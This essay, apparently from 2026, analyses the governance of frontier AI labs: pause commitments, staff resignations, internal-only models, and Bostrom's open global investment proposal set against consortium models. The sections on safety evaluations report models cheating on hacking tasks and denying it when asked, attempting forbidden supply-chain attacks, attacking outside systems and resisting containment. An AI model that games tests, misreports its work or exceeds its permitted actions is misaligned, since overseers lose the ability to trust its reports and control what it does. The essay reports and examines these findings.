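Google owns both Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 3.8 Flash, yet they are almost 55 percentage points apart, a wider gap than the one between GPT-6.2 Astra and Grok 4.7, which have very different owners. The two Gemini models belong to different generations, and Google sells its Flash models as the faster, cheaper option. Training methods and model size could each explain a gap this large, so the figures are not enough to isolate the effect of governance.

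The differences among the best models may also be noise. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1% as well, but with an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking changes with the test, too. Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

Gray Swan has a possible conflict of interest. Its co-founder Zico Kolter chairs the OpenAI committee that can halt a release, and an OpenAI model came first. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy, though it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

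There is no public evidence that Kolter influenced the ranking. A separate test from July had results consistent with the ranking. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes attempts to get four models to help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models held, while those on Google's and xAI's did not.

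Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published less flattering results for the leaders. In July, Constantin's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026) reported that all five frontier models AISI tested for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated. Most did not admit it when asked. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) showed that the model attempted forbidden attacks more often than two earlier OpenAI models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally block such attacks. OpenAI's nonprofit controlled the company when it made all three models, so its ownership cannot explain why the newest behaved worst.

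### Promises to pause

The labs' promises to stop are a better test of their owners than published reports, because keeping one could cost a company far more. These promises appear in published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a lab tests for and what it will do when it finds them. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both retreated from their promises.

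| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier framework | A commitment to pause on its own if its models approached a red line | Commitments to pause |
| Framework in mid-2026 | It will consider pausing, depending on what competitors do | Those commitments are in effect void |
| Outside checks | Promises audits and outside reviews of its risk reports | No audit mechanism |
| Who is responsible | A named type of officer, the Responsible Scaling Officer | Unclear which body could halt a release without top management |

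Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. One reviewer said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Google's framework now also covers manipulation, AI that pursues unintended goals, and models used inside the company. But a lab can add dangers to its framework and still weaken its promises to act on them.

OpenAI and Meta also weakened their promises, so labs under a trust, a nonprofit, a listed parent and a controlling founder have all done so. Competition explains this better than ownership does, though ownership may have affected how much of its promises each lab kept. Anthropic's framework remained the most detailed, and reviewers gave it the best grade.

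The reviewers found the same weakness in every developer's framework: "strict application is not required when competitors do not apply similar practices". Suppose Larkfield and two rivals each have a model that needs six more months of work on its safeguards. If all three have promised to pause regardless of the others, they all stop. If each has promised to pause only if the others do, each can continue because the others are continuing. They could still stop together, but they would need to agree on a date and check that nobody was cheating.

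### Slowing down only if others do

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic said it supported having the option to slow or pause frontier development. OpenAI did the same within days, and Demis Hassabis also said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, these offers would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stopped at the same time on identical terms that others could verify. No company offered to pause first, and the proposals did not specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

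There is a reasonable argument for Anthropic's position. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, only the winner's precautions affect the danger, so everyone is worse off if the most careful team drops out. A lab that stopped alone would also lose revenue, and probably some of its influence over governments and other labs.

The argument depends on Anthropic being more careful than whoever would overtake it. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, said its staff were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would act as responsibly. Every lab can believe this about itself, but at most one can be right. Coxon also complained of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). An exaggerated fear of rivals would make Anthropic's condition for slowing down almost impossible to meet.

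Anthropic has nevertheless slowed some work without waiting for an international agreement. After its models attacked outside systems during tests, it paused its riskiest reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards, according to the commentary *Anthropic Has Some Alignment Problems*. PBS's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some evaluations while they added monitoring. Pausing some work temporarily is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a new model, so these pauses are weak evidence of whether Anthropic would give one up unilaterally.

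### Warnings from staff

Employees can object more freely than a company that has promised investors growth, and many did so in 2026. In July, more than 1,300 people at frontier labs, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, signed a letter calling for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, describes the labs' pauses in training as partly a response to such concerns. The labs might have paused anyway because of the attacks by their own models.

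Coxon's resignation on 8 September drew far more attention. He was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate under so much competitive pressure, though he did not call it fake. He also thought private companies should not decide alone whether to develop this kind of AI.

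Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was warning about what the race would force it to do later. Two colleagues who were staying at the company supported his account of the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. He thought Anthropic was doing its best, but said it had no plan yet for making superintelligent AI safe and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that senior employees tended to be the most concerned.

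By early October David Robinson had left OpenAI, where he had led the writing of the safety reports that the public relies on to judge whether the company's models are safe. He called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

Executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have also argued that safety and capability do not inherently conflict, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. Gray Swan's results partly support this argument, since Claude Opus 5.5 cheated much less than Claude Opus 5, but AISI's finding about GPT-6 Astra counts against it. Nolan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, conceded more to the critics, calling a race towards recursive self-improvement risky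 and favouring both voluntary slowing and binding rules for every company.

Staff can raise such concerns more easily at some labs than at others. Of the nine companies in the index, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. The index's reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops a person from speaking badly of the company, and noted complaints of retaliation at Google DeepMind. It is a good sign about Anthropic that Hubinger and Marks could publicly agree with a departing critic, but this does not show that management acts on what they say.

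### Models kept for internal use

In November, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their strongest internal models could be released safely, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). Both companies reportedly had internal models far more powerful than their public ones, and had found them hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

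Staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. This would keep a dangerous model away from criminals, but it would not stop the race, because the lab could use the model to build a better one. It would also give a few people exclusive access to the most capable AI, which Davidson and colleagues consider one of the main routes to a coup. Internal use can also harm outsiders, as it did Hugging Face.

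Outside testing is weakest at this stage. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that only OpenAI disclosed how its external tests related to internal use, and that it completed those tests after staff had already been using the model widely for some time.

Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases. Both companies acknowledged the problem in their replies, but neither committed to stop training.

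### What resignations can force

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. Leaving would deprive the labs of skilled workers and of the reassurance that comes from employing well-known safety researchers. But it would also remove the people most likely to notice a dangerous result and argue for a delay. If 300 of a lab's 1,000 researchers put safety first and all of them left, the lab would still have most of its researchers but no internal opposition.

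Leaving can also be expensive. Suppose a Larkfield researcher has $3 million of stock that is already hers and $6 million that she will receive only if she stays. If she resigns alone, she gives up the $6 million and Larkfield loses one researcher in 1,000. If 300 people leave together, each still gives up the stock they haven't yet received, but Larkfield has a serious problem. Each of them therefore has a reason to wait for the others to leave, just as each lab has a reason to wait for the others to pause.

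Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his stock would have vested, so it is hard to dismiss his warning as self-interested. Axios contrasts him with researchers, particularly from Google, who resigned over safety after years of work and presumably after receiving their stock. He still owned OpenAI shares, but he had publicly criticised that company too.

Stock exchange listings change these incentives. Once employees can sell the shares they own, they can leave without keeping their savings tied to the company, and early employees may be rich enough not to need another job. Stock they have yet to receive still gives them a reason to stay and to worry that a public warning might lower the share price.

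OpenAI's staff overcame these obstacles in November 2023, but they had jobs waiting at Microsoft and shares to protect. People who leave because they think nobody should build such powerful AI cannot go to a competitor without continuing the work they object to. A mass departure over safety is therefore much harder to organise than one to reinstate a popular chief executive.

A small group could still have considerable influence if its members are hard to replace. The people who run a lab's largest training runs or decide whether its safeguards work could delay a model by refusing to continue, without resigning. There is no public record of staff at a frontier lab stopping a major model this way. Staff will have less leverage as AI takes over more of the research.

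## The open global investment proposal and its rivals

Researchers can warn about a dangerous model or resign over it, but they rarely own enough of a lab to decide what it does. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who helped devise the 2013 race model, has proposed spreading ownership across the world. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) describes AGI companies that sell shares to investors in every country and follow their home government's safety rules. In return, that government promises not to seize the companies or tax away their profits.

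Bostrom considers the present arrangement an imperfect version of the open global investment model. When he wrote, Alphabet and Meta were publicly traded, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were private companies that few people could invest in. He is not strongly committed to the proposal and mainly wants people to compare it with others, such as nationalising the labs. He intends it for the years before superintelligence, after which he expects the world to need a different kind of government.

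He argues for relying on existing law because courts have long protected shareholders' property, whereas nobody has tested an institution invented for AGI. Wide ownership would also give powerful people in many countries a personal reason to oppose a seizure of the company. A rival state that could buy part of an American AGI company might be under a little less pressure to build its own.

### Who gets the income and who gets the votes

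Under Bostrom's plan, shareholders would receive the profits, and the home government would collect most of the tax on those profits. He hopes that charities with a mission to benefit humanity will own a significant part of each company. Governments and pension funds could also hold shares for people too poor to invest.

The votes could go to a much smaller group. Bostrom imagines a company called AGI Corp, with three classes of stock that carry one, ten and 1,000 votes per share. The table applies those voting rights to an invented total of 1 billion shares.

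| Class | Who could buy it | Number of shares | Part of the profits | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Anyone in the world | 900 million | 90% | 7.6% |
| B | Citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI | 90 million | 9% | 7.6% |
| C | Founders and other key parties from those countries | 10 million | 1% | 84.7% |

Bostrom would prefer both income and votes to spread widely, but he gives reasons why the two might be distributed differently. Founders may refuse to list a company unless they can protect its original mission. The United States already limits foreigners' voting rights in some defence companies, and would probably want similar limits for AGI companies. It could also offer shares with extra votes to countries that join it in restricting exports of AI chips.

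These reasons weaken his case that rivals would gain a say in the company. He suggests that no country should own more than about 20% of AGI Corp. In this example, if China bought the full 20% in Class A shares, it would have 1.7% of the votes. It might value the income but would have almost no influence over what the company built.

### What a small country or a pension fund could buy

Some governments already own part of a frontier lab. Singapore's sovereign wealth fund, GIC, is one of Anthropic's largest investors and is keeping its stake after the listing, according to CNA's *GIC, one of Anthropic’s largest investors, to stay invested beyond IPO* (2026). Some of the largest US public pension plans also stand to gain, according to Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*.

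Suppose a rich country of 5 million people had bought 1% of Anthropic at the listing, when the company was worth about $1.5 trillion. The stake would have cost $15 billion, or $3,000 per person. If Anthropic later paid out $500 billion a year, the country would receive $5 billion a year, or $1,000 per person, before any American tax. A pension fund that bought $500 million of shares at the same price would own 0.03% of the company and receive about $167 million a year. Such payouts are a long way off. The Irish Times expects Anthropic to spend its first years on the market asking investors for patience while it burns billions of dollars (*After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?*, 2026).

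The country would have little more than 0.5% of the general vote, because all the public shares together carry at most 49.9%. The pension fund would have about 0.02%. Neither could change the result of a vote if Anthropic's founders agreed with each other. A 1% stake in SpaceX would have cost about $18 billion at its listing and carried roughly a third of 1% of the votes.

The price also depends on when an investor can buy. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, but they opened at $111.50, and the company was briefly valued at more than $2 trillion, according to *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026). A country that bought its 1% at that valuation would have paid more than $20 billion.

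### A national project, an international laboratory or a consortium

Bostrom compares his plan with three others, each with a historical model. A national project would resemble the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. An international laboratory would resemble CERN, the physics organisation near Geneva, and a consortium would resemble Intelsat, which built a global satellite network.

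| Model | Who decides | Who pays | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open global investment | The company's directors, with a government veto | Private and public investors | The home government may break its promises |
| National project | The president and appointed officials | Taxpayers in one country | Nobody outside the government can refuse |
| CERN for AGI | Member states, with one vote each if it copies CERN | Member states, according to national income if it copies CERN | Keeping the technology secret |
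| Intelsat for AGI | Member states, with votes according to investment or use | Member states and perhaps companies | Slow to negotiate, and its largest member may dominate |

Supporters of nationalisation can argue that voters should control such an important technology. Bostrom answers that a wholly American project would exclude 95.8% of the world's population, and that Americans might not control it either. Harry Truman did not learn of the Manhattan Project until he became president, and only a few congressional leaders knew it existed.

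Bostrom also compares the plans by their Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. The coefficient for global wealth is about 0.89, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. A project owned equally by all Americans and no one else would score 0.96, so by this measure his plan is slightly more equal.

That comparison works better for income than for power. In the AGI Corp example, a few founders could hold all the Class C shares and 85% of the votes. Even if the remaining votes were spread as widely as ordinary shares are today, the coefficient for votes would be about 0.99. An American with no savings would have a vote in a democratic national project but none in AGI Corp.

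A laboratory like CERN would include more countries and might be more acceptable to rivals. However, Bostrom doubts that it could keep secrets with staff from all over the world, some perhaps under diplomatic protection. Secrecy matters little for CERN, which publishes its physics results, but a thief could run stolen AGI before anyone had made it safe. An international laboratory might also be slow, and its existence alone would not stop companies or countries from running competing projects.

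Intelsat is a more encouraging precedent for a technology with commercial uses. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes how the United States and its allies founded Intelsat in 1964. Members invested money, paid for the service and earned a return. Their votes depended on how much they used international telephones. The United States had 60.1% of the votes at first and was guaranteed at least 50.5%.

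The allies still had some power, because the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes on 14 kinds of important decision. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. If the members were still deadlocked after 60 days, the requirement for some of these decisions fell to 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay a budget or a launch but not block it forever. A permanent agreement in 1973 capped the American vote at 40%.

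Intelsat reached global coverage in five years, in time to broadcast the moon landing. But taking over the network would not have let one member overpower the others, so none had much to gain from it. The Soviet Union also built a rival system, which stayed small, but a small rival would be much more worrying if it were training AGI.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the Intelsat rules. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making chips. The members would hire one or more existing labs to develop AGI and ban frontier training everywhere else in their territory.

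The United States would have 52% of the votes and could make routine decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into AGI or whether to release model weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. The United States could therefore block a major decision, as could any four of the other founders. Companies could buy shares but not vote. Countries outside the project would receive a share of the equity and cheap access to AI if they stopped training frontier models themselves.

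Forethought tentatively considers this kind of project the best feasible option. Bostrom thinks his plan would be quicker, because it needs no treaty and little public money, and existing labs would be more likely to accept it. He concedes that other countries might see a consortium of governments as more legitimate, and might find it easier under one to keep their share of the profits out of the American tax system.

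### One Western project or several

Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one AGI company or several. In the single-company version of his plan, governments would subsidise AGI Corp, obstruct its competitors and let it buy them. The company could then slow down to test its safeguards without a domestic competitor overtaking it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding teams usually makes disaster more likely.

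Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) accepts that a merger would reduce racing between Western labs, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside one project can still compete, and regulation could slow separate companies down. Competitors have reasons to look for faults in each other's systems and to publish safety research. China might respond to a merger by combining its own labs and speeding up.

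The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and more government help, but spies would try harder to break into it because it would hold everything worth stealing.

A merger would remove the rival labs, which are best able to notice an abuse because they have the expertise to find a hidden loyalty in a model and an incentive to publicise it. Competition also pushes each lab to sell its best models soon and cheaply, while a monopoly could keep them for itself or its government. A single project would probably work more closely with the president, leaving fewer independent centres of power. Forethought suggests limiting the project's rights and letting many companies sell its models, but warns that a monopoly could abandon these rules more easily than rival companies could stop competing.

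Forethought concludes that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but stresses how uncertain this is. The conclusion depends partly on its estimate that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI is below 10%. Somebody who thinks the risk is 50% could reasonably accept more concentrated power in exchange for more time. It also depends on governments being able to regulate the race and on labs competing to look safe. In 2026, the labs weakened their promises to pause, which is evidence that they won't compete on safety, at least when caution requires a large sacrifice.

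The international project Forethought favoured in 2026 would also be a near-monopoly. Its main advantage over a merged American lab is that several governments could refuse a dangerous plan. That helps only if the United States keeps obeying the rules once it has AGI, and the 2024 research note had already raised the concern that any single project might ignore its checks. Forethought's proposed safeguards for the consortium are partly physical. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, all the founders would have switches to shut them down, and decrypting the model weights would require six founders.

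### Access and open weights as a check on power

If several labs remain, governments could still limit how far the leader gets ahead. Forethought proposes requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best. The leader could also be required to sell competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute it used for its best one. Effective compute counts improvements in algorithms as well as additional chips. Competitors would be about a year behind if the leader's effective compute grew tenfold every year, and about a month behind if it grew tenfold every month, so the rule would keep limiting the lead as research sped up.

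Using a model through a lab's service gives outsiders a weaker check on those who control it than having a copy of its weights. A lab can close a customer's account, and the American government made two of Anthropic's models unavailable for 19 days in June 2026. Nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a university or foreign government could keep using its own copy even if the lab and its government both objected.

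Criminals could also keep a downloaded model permanently. They could train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, then run it where the developer could not monitor them. If researchers later found that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, the developer could not withdraw it. Publishing the weights of the best models would also help other labs catch up, which could intensify the race.

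Bostrom's *Strategic implications of openness in AI development* (2017) found the short-term effects of openness mostly beneficial but the long-term effects complex. Openness about safety measures and goals looked good in both the short and long term. A lab can publish how it tests a model and what it trains the model to value without giving anyone a copy of it, but outsiders then have to trust that the description is accurate.

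As a compromise, a lab could delay publishing a model's weights until software companies had used newer models to fix the vulnerabilities the older one could exploit. This works less well for biological weapons, because people cannot update their bodies the way they update software. Someone other than the lab would also have to decide how long to wait, since a lab can always cite safety as a reason to keep a profitable model to itself.

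### Wealth, political power and seizure

Bostrom's plan rewards people who are already rich. A country of 5 million people with an average income of $1,000 a year would have to spend its entire national income for three years to buy 1% of Anthropic. Bostrom agrees that poorer countries would have very little influence per person, but argues that they would have even less over a national project or a private company. He adds that taxes on the companies and their shareholders would pay for public services in many countries.

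Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about the risks of AI, objected that Bostrom's plan would let founders and early investors keep enormous gains from contributing to the danger. Dai had turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth $1 billion, to avoid doing so. Bostrom replied that governments should be reluctant to confiscate money from people who followed the existing rules, but could tax the largest fortunes more heavily, such as by taking an extra 10% of gains above $1 trillion. That tax would reduce a founder's wealth without reducing their voting power in the company.

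Shareholder votes matter most if an AGI company becomes as powerful as a state. Forethought argues that corporate governance was never designed to control political power and has not been tested in that role. Even if the chief executive obeyed the shareholders, the largest shareholders would be choosing something close to a government. In many listed companies, a few fund managers control those votes. Bostrom notes that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street control about a quarter of the votes in the large companies that make up the S&P 500.

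Bostrom argues that open global investment provides two vetoes, because both the company and the government must agree before a dangerous project goes ahead, whereas a national project needs only the government's agreement. This is an advantage when the two disagree, as Anthropic and the Pentagon did, but it offers no protection if a president and a founder want the same thing.

The government might also seize the company. Defence contractors protect themselves partly by spreading factories across politicians' districts. An AGI company could do less of this because it would employ few people for its size, and it might be blamed for unemployment. Bostrom therefore wants influential people at home and abroad to own its shares. He would also put some data centres overseas and perhaps give foreign governments a joint off switch. For example, nine countries could hold keys, and the American data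 centres would run only while at least four of them sent signals. Any six could then shut the data centres down by withholding their signals. The American government would have little reason to accept such a switch, and once it controlled the data centres, it could try to remove the switch.

Bostrom has a stronger argument in the American Constitution, which requires the government to pay for property it takes, including from foreigners. Treaties offer less protection because Congress can override one with a later law. Informal agreements are weaker still. In 1944 the United States promised Britain to continue full cooperation on atomic energy after the war, but it ended that cooperation in 1946.

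But compensation replaces only the income from a share. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of about $100 million to the Sioux Nation for land the United States took in the 1870s. The Sioux have refused the money because they want the land. Similarly, if a foreign government had bought shares to get a say over AGI, compensation for losing them would not restore that say.

A government can also take control of a company without owning it. When the Commerce Department made Anthropic withdraw its best models, investors kept their shares, so a promise not to nationalise the company would not have prevented the order. Because Bostrom wants governments to keep the power to block unsafe products, his plan needs rules that distinguish safety orders from political interference. The United States had no such rules in June 2026.

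### What the 2026 listings changed

The listings of SpaceX and Anthropic brought their ownership much closer to Bostrom's model. Anyone with a suitable brokerage account can now buy shares in these two frontier labs, which were private when Bostrom wrote.

Anthropic also set aside up to 20% of its offering for individual investors, as Revell (2026) reports in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. This was at most 196 million shares, worth about $16 billion at the offer price, or only about 1% of the company.

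Control hardly spread. Musk kept about 82% of the votes at SpaceX, and Anthropic's founders have a narrow majority of the general vote when they vote together. Bostrom's proposal allowed for founders with extra votes, so this does not contradict it. But investors bought record amounts of stock without votes, which shows that selling shares to the world will not spread control unless a law requires voting rights or a major investor insists on them.

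The listings provide less evidence about whether wide ownership can prevent a seizure or calm a race. Bostrom's plan also calls for government guarantees to investors, and Anthropic went public while still fighting the Pentagon in court. Amazon apparently played a part in the June withdrawal of Anthropic's models. It may have been right to report a weakness in the safeguards, but the episode shows that a shareholder with other interests, including its own AI business and government contracts, will not always defend a lab's independence.
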